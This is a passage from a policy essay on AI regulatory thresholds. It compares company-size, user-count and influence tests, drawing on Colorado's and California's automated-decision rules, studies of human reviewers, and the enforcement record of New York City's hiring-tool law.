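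The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether covert persuasion is a serious danger. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, and they paid participants to use the chatbot often. But they deliberately kept their instructions restrained, and a determined company could train its model to be more persuasive. The study covered only one political issue, and it gives no reason to assume that effects on prices, wages or access to work are equally weak, since a pricing system doesn't have to persuade anyone.

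### Making the company the unit

A company can give a harmless model harmful instructions, which is one reason to regulate the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier of AI. A covered developer would have duties for its activities as a whole, whichever model they involved.

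Some of the risks they describe do not come from any single model. A hostile government might steal a secret training method that a developer failed to protect. A developer might have a capable agent that knows little about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a lot about them, which are more dangerous together than separately. Or a developer might run hundreds of small models as a team, each trained with too little computation to meet any threshold.

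They compare AI with banking and medicines. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug law mainly regulates products. An AI developer is more like the bank, because it keeps changing and running its systems after release.

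Regulating the company also means regulators don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities in its systems. If a company's duties began only when it discovered such an ability, it would have a reason not to look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a duty to publish an up-to-date account of how each public system should behave. This could help against hidden persuasion. If a company promised political neutrality but secretly instructed its chatbot to oppose basic income, the regulator could punish the false statement without having to prove that anyone changed their mind. Velez and colleagues suggest that an outsider might catch such a company by sending its chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and watching for answers that become more political.

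Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is actively considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute points to a precedent in the securities industry, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as a framework that keeps pace with its industry and draws on its expertise. Relying on that expertise creates a risk that the industry will control its own regulator. Lawfare regards this as a problem to solve through the organisation's governance, but there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to find knowledgeable board members who don't depend on one of them.

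### When 45 million people use a service

The Digital Services Act also uses a threshold based on size, but applies it to a service rather than a whole company. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it covers search engines as well as platforms. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

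The decision to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) was easy because the service had reported 159 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) says that OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks from the service and its algorithms, including the spread of illegal content, by January 2027. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services in the two top categories after the designation.

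A user count suits harms like covert persuasion, where the total effect depends on how many people the system reaches and nobody has to show that any one of them was significantly affected. The count is a poor guide to other dangers. A model that can break into well-defended networks could do great damage with 200 users, while a recipe app with 50 million may do none. The count also depends on whether people reach the model through one app or several. If two rival apps used the same model and had 40 million users each, neither would meet the threshold, although together they might reach more people than a single service that did.

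Company-based thresholds have gaps too. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, but argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because new risks will tend to appear there first.

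Other critics would still assess models but improve the definition of a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risks and to keep the definition updated. This would cover a small developer with a dangerous model, but it would do less about a large developer that protected its secrets poorly or combined several unremarkable models.

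### Rivals or layers

The tests can mostly apply together, because they place duties on different organisations, such as a lender, the vendor of a ranking tool and the developer of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace all others. They leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, where individuals most often need protection.

When a law requires a system to meet two tests before any duty begins, each test can exempt dangerous systems that the other would catch. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that applies when either test is met catches 96% of the dangerous systems and 19% of the harmless ones. A law that requires both catches 64% of the dangerous systems and 1% of the harmless ones. The gap between the two laws would be smaller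 in practice, because large companies tend to train large models and the tests would often give the same result.

For light duties such as reporting, it makes sense to cover any developer that meets either a model threshold, such as training compute, or a company threshold, such as revenue. For severe ones such as a ban on release, it makes sense to require both. California's SB 53 requires both high training compute and high revenue for its heavier duties, but these include publishing a safety framework, which costs a well-funded developer little. For a duty like that, it would make more sense to require only one of the two, provided the revenue threshold applied only to developers of advanced AI.

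Records of serious incidents would be the best evidence for choosing whether to assess decisions, uses, models or companies. For each incident, investigators could check which thresholds the decision, the system's purpose, the model and the company would have met the day before. If 60 out of 100 incidents came from developers that spent less than $1 billion, a company threshold at that level would be a poor main defence. The incident reports that laws now require aren't enough for this comparison, because several of those laws require them only from developers above a compute threshold. Regulators would also need reports from hospitals, banks and the people harmed.

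Experiments could answer narrower questions. An auditor could run the law firm's 500 applications through the three tools separately and then together, and compare who gets an interview. Researchers could also repeat the persuasion study with prices or job advertisements. If small effects in those fields added up to a large total, the case for thresholds based on reach would be stronger, even where no individual has a serious complaint.

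## How much influence an AI output must have

Lenders rarely refuse someone on a credit score alone. The score usually goes to a clerk, who can follow it, weigh it against other evidence or ignore it. Laws on automated decisions therefore include an influence test as part of their threshold, to determine how much an AI output shaped the final decision. Training-compute and capability thresholds have no such test because they apply to a model regardless of how people later use it to make decisions. Lawmakers disagree about whether a person's involvement should put an output below the threshold. Colorado and California have taken nearly opposite positions in rules that businesses in both states must follow from 1 January 2027.

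### Three clerks and seven wordings

Ada, Boris and Clara are loan clerks who see the same credit score. Ada refuses everyone below a fixed score without opening the file. Boris reads the file, but gives the score more weight than anything else and goes against it only when he finds something striking. Clara treats the score as one of five things she checks, and it decides the outcome only in close cases.

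The table applies seven legal wordings to them, although some of these laws do not cover private lenders. New York City's law, for example, concerns hiring and promotion.

| Wording | Source | Ada | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Article 22 of the GDPR | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Substantially replace" | California's privacy rules | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
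| "Draws strongly" | The CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| "Substantially assist" | New York City's hiring law | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| "Principal basis" | US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| "Materially influence" | Colorado's 2026 law | Covered | Covered | Covered in close cases |
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 law | Covered | Covered | Covered |

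This order follows the legal definitions of the terms, which can differ from what the words suggest. California defines "substantially replace" as making a decision without human involvement, which is nearly the same as "solely", though it sounds much weaker. For an output to "substantially assist" a decision, New York City's rules generally require it to count for more than any other criterion or to overrule the other evidence. The phrase alone sounds as if it would cover Clara.

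Much also depends on which step counts as the decision. *SCHUFA* covers Boris's case by treating the agency's score, rather than the refusal, as the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a system that analyzes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The AI fully automates the evaluation, even if a manager later chooses whom to hire. An applicant rejected with a rating of 12% would say that the system made the decision, though the employer's lawyer would attribute it to the manager.

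### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The word "capable" brings in all of Clara's files, because the score could have changed her mind about any applicant, even though it did so for only a few.

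The duties were heavy for such a broad test. Organisations that used these systems had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A small lender whose clerks only glanced at a score would have had much the same work as one that based its decisions on the score alone.

Lawmakers had been trying to revise the Act since Governor Jared Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They postponed it to 30 June 2026. Opponents sued in federal court, and an order of 27 April blocked enforcement, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The Trump administration had also issued an executive order against state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would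 not enforce the Act over the summer.

The legislature passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. It does not take effect until January 2027, so the old duties would have applied for six months if nobody had stopped them. The lawsuit challenged the 2024 Act, so anyone who wants a court to block Colorado's rules after this year will have to show what is wrong with the new ones.

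### What counts as material influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* broadly defines automated decision-making technology as anything that uses personal data and computation to produce an output that helps someone make or guide a decision about an individual. But most of the bill's duties apply only when the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

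A decision is consequential if it concerns someone's access, eligibility, selection or pay in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Prices and other terms count only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A loan at 40% interest may therefore count even if one at half a point above the usual rate does not. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the list no longer includes legal services, which the 2024 Act covered.

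Under the Act, an output materially influences a decision if it is both a "non-de minimis" (more than negligible) factor in making the decision and affects the outcome. It can do this by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The second condition can be hard to apply. Suppose Clara refuses an applicant because his income is too low, and his score is also poor. She would have refused him without the score, so on a strict reading it did not affect the outcome. But the phrase about altering "how" a decision is made suggests that the process matters too, and Clara did take the score into account. The strict reading would also make the applicant depend on Clara's account of what she would have done without the score, which she may not know herself.

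The exemptions fall into several groups:

- **Ordinary software.** Calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets are exempt, although a spreadsheet loses the exemption if it uses machine learning or needs no human analysis.
- **Summaries.** A tool that summarises or organises information for a person is exempt if it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.
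- **General chatbots.** A chatbot that gives people information or answers questions is exempt only if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using its output for them.
- **Particular activities.** These include routine scheduling, advertising, search, content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

Insurance and health care are on the new Colorado law's list of seven areas, but many of the companies that make decisions in those areas have few or no new duties. Insurers subject to the state's existing rules on unfair discrimination by algorithms count as complying with the new law. Most health-care organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt except when they make employment decisions, though they must still tell patients in general terms that they use such technology. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm,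 describes protections of this kind as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act.

### What Colorado gives a person after a refusal

A business must tell people that it uses a covered system, which it can do through a prominent public notice. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what role the system played. The person can then ask for more information, correct factual errors in the data and request "meaningful human review" of the decision. The business has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

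Human involvement therefore works differently here than under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender is not exempt just because a clerk took part in the original decision. Review by a qualified person is one of the safeguards that then apply.

Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before he can act. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the Act voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

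The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. He may also clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". A presumption would help with Clara's low-income applicant. If the score was in the file Clara read, the law could presume that it mattered unless the lender showed otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar solution for refusals that closely follow a SCHUFA score.

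### How California narrowed its rules

California regulates automated decisions through its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The California Privacy Protection Agency's October 2024 draft rules, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, would have covered a score that a human used as a "key factor" in a decision. They would have covered Boris's refusals and might have covered some of Clara's.

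The agency published a formal proposal that November, and businesses objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and should cover only decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

In May 2025 the agency changed the wording from "substantially facilitate" human decision-making to "substantially replace" it. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency said it wanted to focus "at this time" on a riskier use, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. It made several other cuts.

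| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A key factor in a human's decision | A decision without human involvement |
| Kind of decision | Provision or denial of a service, and access to it | Provision or denial only |
| Areas | Also insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Finance and lending, housing, education, work, health care |
| Allocation of work | Not limited to employees | Employees only |
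| Advertising | Profiling for behavioural advertising | Excluded |

The change on work affects people who find jobs through apps. Uber's ride allocation met the test in Amsterdam, but California counts the allocation of work as a significant decision only for employees, so a self-employed driver there could not rely on that part of the definition. Software that sets the driver's pay would still qualify, because California's rules include compensation for independent contractors.

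According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a decision has human involvement if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must give notice before it uses the system, explain the logic and the result on request, and usually let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human.

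EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that a rule leaving out tools that merely assist ignores how such decisions are made, because people over-rely on automated systems. The agency kept its wording but said it might revisit the definition. Under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), the rules took effect on 1 January 2026, with a further year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

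### The boiler loan in Denver and Los Angeles

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler applies in Denver and gets the same refusal. Colorado's law covers the refusal even though a clerk signed it, because lending is on the law's list and the clerk used the score. The lender must tell her within 30 days that a score played a part, and can do so in the notice that federal credit law already requires.

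The AI-written summary of her file is probably exempt if it only summarises. The lender would then not have to mention the summary, even if it left out the hospital letter about her missed payments. The right to human review may still help her, because Colorado requires the reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which should include the letter. She can also correct false facts in her data, but the law gives her no right to have the score changed.

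In Los Angeles the refusal is a significant decision, but whether California's rules apply depends on what the clerk did. If he understands the score, considers other relevant information and is free to lend, the rules do not apply, and the applicant gets no notice, explanation or opt-out under them. She could argue that he never considered the relevant information, because he read a machine's summary instead of the letter. That is a good argument, but she would first have to find out how he spent those few minutes, and the rules would make the lender explain itself only if she is right.

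California's privacy act exempts much of the personal information that federal financial-privacy law covers, so a lender may be exempt regardless of the clerk's role. The influence test matters more for employers and landlords, who usually cannot rely on that exemption.

### Whether reviewers correct what they review

Both states assume that a competent person can correct a bad output. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

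They first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left gender and nationality out.

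Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them advice from the fair AI and 477 advice from the generic AI, while 460 had no AI. They warned the generic group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

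The generic AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices. Professionals without AI tended to favour women over men. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants. The professionals' own preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, so the AI's bias was added to theirs.

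Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (a tendency to accept it too readily). For an influence test, it matters more that people who often rejected the advice still let it change who got the job. California's rules would normally exempt such decisions if the reviewers understood the advice, but under Colorado's there would be a strong argument that the output had materially influenced the decisions.

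The experiment is limited because the professionals saw only six facts about each person and never met anyone, and nobody's career depended on the results. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right, which real employers and lenders often can't give.

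### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, had already drawn a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). After reviewing 41 such policies, he argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency that promises human oversight can adopt a flawed algorithm with less scrutiny and then avoid responsibility for the results.

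Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to review its case. This is more demanding than requiring only that reviewers have training and authority, because a trained reviewer with full authority may still miss most errors.

His review concerns governments, and much of the evidence comes from criminal justice. The best-known experiment there, by Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, gave people information about defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not improve accuracy. But *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, reports that it did, although people with the score still did worse than the algorithm alone. Both report that the score had a racially unequal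 effect on people's judgements.

### What newer research adds

Recent findings are more mixed than Green's. *Man and machine* describes research from 2025 in which people often overrode AI recommendations, and some judges did better than the algorithm. Information outside the algorithm's inputs helped predict those judges' decisions, which suggests they noticed something useful in the cases. The same information made predictions of the weaker judges' decisions less accurate.

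However, frequent overrides are not always a sign of healthy oversight. A 2024 sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, also covered in *Man and machine*, found that age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences as a result. A law that rewarded a high override rate would have counted those departures as good oversight.

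Human review can also get worse as the AI system gets better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, describes earlier research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. One explanation is that people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. If so, review may be weakest where the remaining errors are rare and hard to spot.

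Influence also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Testing the tool's influence in the first month would have produced a different result from testing it a few years later.

This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a reviewer generally removes an output's influence. Review may still be useful, because some judges clearly improved on the algorithm and most of these experiments measured people with little training in when to distrust the advice.

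### The case for exempting reviewed decisions

The best argument for California's approach is that it gives lenders a financial reason to use human reviewers. Suppose notices, explanations and appeals cost a lender 25 euros per refusal, while a proper review costs 20. If the law exempts reviewed refusals from those duties, the lender saves 5 euros on each one by hiring reviewers. If the duties apply either way, review raises the total from 25 to 45 euros, and a lender that looks only at its own costs will automate everything.

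On the figures used at the start, that review would prevent 50 euros of harm per refusal. A law that covers reviewed decisions could therefore leave applicants worse off if it results in nobody reading their files. Colorado addresses this by giving refused applicants a right to review afterwards. But many will never ask for one, and a reviewer who starts from a finished refusal may be reluctant to reverse it.

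Defenders can also argue that the alternative, a test covering every output that could make a difference, is too broad. Almost every office decision now involves software that sorts, flags or suggests something, and such a test would require so many notices that people would stop reading them, much as they ignore cookie banners. People treated unfairly by a human decision-maker also have other protection, since discrimination law applies whether or not the decision-maker used a score.

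If a lender can pay someone one euro to glance at each file and sign it, this fake review costs less than both the 20-euro real review and the 25 euros of duties. An exemption for human review then rewards the worst form of oversight. It can work only if there is a legal way to distinguish a real review from a mere signature.

### What makes involvement meaningful

The UK has the same problem because the test in its 2025 Act is whether human involvement was "meaningful". Under the Act, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, but little else is specified. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had already set out criteria in its guidance on AI and data protection.

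The ICO expects reviewers to actively check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, look at all the available data and consider additional factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may regard the decisions as solely automated.

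| What the reviewer needs | ICO guidance | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the output | Yes | Yes | Yes, including its limitations |
| Power to change the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention to other evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, primary evidence where available |
| Training | Competence | Not stated separately | Yes |
| Independence from the output | No routine agreement | Not stated separately | Must not "default" to it |
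| Effect of meeting the test | Decision is not solely automated | Rules do not apply | Person has received the review she asked for |

Colorado has the most demanding definition but uses it only for appeals. California would benefit more from it, because a lenient test there removes every protection in the rules.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design and adds some conditions that none of these texts spells out. Training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Overriding the system should not harm an employee's career, as it might where managers judge staff by how many files they close. Even a clerk with full formal authority to override the system may be discouraged from doing so if each override takes ten minutes and leads to a conversation with his supervisor.

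### What measurement could settle

The obvious statistic is how often reviewers overturn the output. A lender with an override rate of zero over 50,000 files would struggle to claim that anyone was reviewing them. Above zero, the figure is hard to interpret, as a short formula shows:

$$o = e \times d + (1 - e) \times f$$

Here $o$ is the override rate, $e$ the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that they overturn.

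Suppose 5% of AI outputs are wrong at each of two lenders. Reviewers at Northern Credit overturn 80% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones. Reviewers at Southern Credit overturn 10% of the wrong outputs and 4.7% of the correct ones. Both groups overturn about 5% of all outputs, but Northern's reviewers catch eight times as many errors.

To tell them apart, a regulator could have the lenders mix invented applications containing known errors into the clerks' ordinary work. With 60 such files, a catch rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is too rough to rank similar lenders, but easily good enough to separate Northern from Southern. The test would not delay any real applicant's loan.

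In the earlier example, a 20-euro review was worth its cost only if the lender's reviewers caught at least one error in five. A law could require a minimum catch rate for the exemption, perhaps much higher than one in five where a mistake could cause someone to lose her home. This would answer the incentive argument and most of Green's objection, because a lender would be exempt only if it had evidence that its reviewers catch enough errors.

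Planted errors test whether review is a good safeguard, but they don't measure how much influence the output has. To measure this, two clerks could read the same real files, one with the score and one without, with only one of their decisions on each file taking effect. Suppose each reads 1,000 files from applicants with poor scores. If clerks like Boris refuse 70% with the score and 40% without it, the score raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, give or take about four. If clerks like Clara refuse 42% with the score and 40% without it, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

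The comparison has to concentrate on people with poor scores, or on groups such as women or foreign nationals, because a score could change who gets refused without changing the overall refusal rate. Gaudeul and colleagues found the generic AI's bias only because they had a group with no AI and compared choices by gender and nationality. If they had looked only at how often reviewers overrode the AI, the reviewers would have seemed thoroughly independent.

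Businesses already hold some of the necessary data, and Colorado will require them to keep records for at least three years. The Act does not specifically require override rates or tests with planted errors. The attorney general could give weight to both through the power to adopt "objective indicators" of material influence, and a lender that wanted to show that its score barely mattered would then have a reason to produce this evidence.

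## How each threshold can be gamed

Gaming a significance threshold means changing a system, its description or its test results to stay below the threshold, and much of it is legal. The organisation that applies the test is tempted to do this because it usually saves money if the result is below the threshold. For example, a lender that wants to show that its score barely matters has a reason to collect good evidence, but also to rearrange its paperwork so that the score seems to matter less than it does.

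Staying below the line pays when

$$S > m + q \times F$$

where $S$ is what the organisation saves by avoiding the safeguards, $m$ is the cost of the change that gets it below the line, $q$ is the chance that an authority catches a violation, and $F$ is the penalty. If the change is lawful, there is no violation to catch and the last term is zero. An employer that can avoid a 20,000-dollar audit by spending 2,000 dollars on a new hiring procedure saves 18,000 dollars, however high the fines are. Larger fines deter employers from lying about a system, but not from redesigning their procedures to fall outside a definition.

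| Approach | Who classifies | What a low answer saves | What they can change | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-based test | The organisation that makes the decision | Human review, notices, explanations | The reviewer's role, or the number of steps | The person affected, if she finds out, then a regulator or court |
| Use list | The provider | Testing, documentation, oversight | The stated purpose, or how it divides the system | A supervising authority |
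| Training compute | The developer | Safety tests, incident reports, security | How it makes the model, and what it counts | A regulator with access to chip records |
| Capability threshold | The developer | Stronger security, limits on release | The choice of tests and the effort put into them | Outside evaluators, if the developer lets them in |

The effect on a person is the hardest part of a threshold to manipulate. A lender that refuses a woman a loan to fix her boiler can't change how much the refusal affects her. But it can get around the other conditions of an effect-based test, for example by having a clerk sign refusals without reading them so that they don't appear fully automated. Providers can get around a use list by misdescribing their systems, especially where they assess their own exemptions, as they do under the AI Act's filter.

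### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented case is the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers only automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions, and adds a test of how much the tool influences the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

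The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is about 0.98. In American anti-discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

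The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer meets the definition if it does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
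- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. The law therefore doesn't cover a points table that a manager wrote by hand, even if it is badly biased.

The second condition is easy to design around. An employer could award 60 points for holding the required licence and up to 40 for an AI score, so that the licence carries more weight on paper. But if all 200 applicants hold the licence, they all get the same 60 points, and only the AI score affects their ranking. The definition, read literally, doesn't cover this tool, even though its scores determine who gets an interview.

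While DCWP was drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition was too narrow. Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that some companies shelved their audits once the definition changed. In the law's first weeks, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies with public results.

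### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers about five months after the law took effect and searched for the documents that employers had to provide. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence to count. It may also have sent its notices by email, or audited the tool without publishing the result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The 18 audits the students found would mean about 8% compliance if 60% of the 391 employers used covered tools, but about 90% if only 5% did.

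Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and there is no formal way to challenge their decision. Two employers can use the same vendor's tool and reach opposite conclusions because they describe its role in hiring differently. The vendor has no duties under the law, and the city keeps no central collection of audits that someone could check for gaps.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published theirs. Withholding an audit can make financial sense even for an employer that expects to be caught, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine, which the study puts at 547,500 dollars a year (1,500 dollars a day).

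An auditor can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only group with a ratio below 0.8 is the 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. Omitting it is defensible, because selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 0.90. But the same rule would hide a real bias against any group that small.

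Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, which explains some of the missing audits. Dropping the tools isn't evasion, but it doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who take over.

### The Comptroller's audit and the new commissioner

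The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article from a consultancy that sells bias audits.

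DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 had already published an audit, so they had accepted that the law applied to them. The review did not cover employers that had decided they were exempt.

DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not had many complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Applicants are unlikely to complain when they don't know that software screened them. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and found that DCWP could look for violations but rarely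 did.

DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Those steps were the most likely to uncover employers that had wrongly excluded themselves.

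Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the New York City agency in 2026 with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, in its November note *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine has emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

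The definition looks likely to stay. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) covers topics as varied as junk fees, subscriptions and funeral prices, but lists no change to the hiring-tool rules. More inspectors will raise the risk for employers that use a covered tool without an audit, but not for those that have lawfully arranged their criteria so that the tool never carries the most weight.

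### Federal agencies that grade their own systems

US federal agencies have a reason to avoid classifying their AI uses as high-impact, even though they don't face fines or lose customers. Memorandum M-25-21 attaches extra duties to high-impact AI, and each agency decides for itself which of its uses qualify.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, with 445 labelled high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. It labelled 59% of its 367 uses high-impact, compared with about 7% for the other agencies combined. Part of the gap must come from the department's hospitals, since medical uses often meet the definition. But its high-impact list also includes a voice bot for call centres, which a less cautious agency might have left off. FedScoop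 also found substantial variation in what agencies disclose as high-impact.

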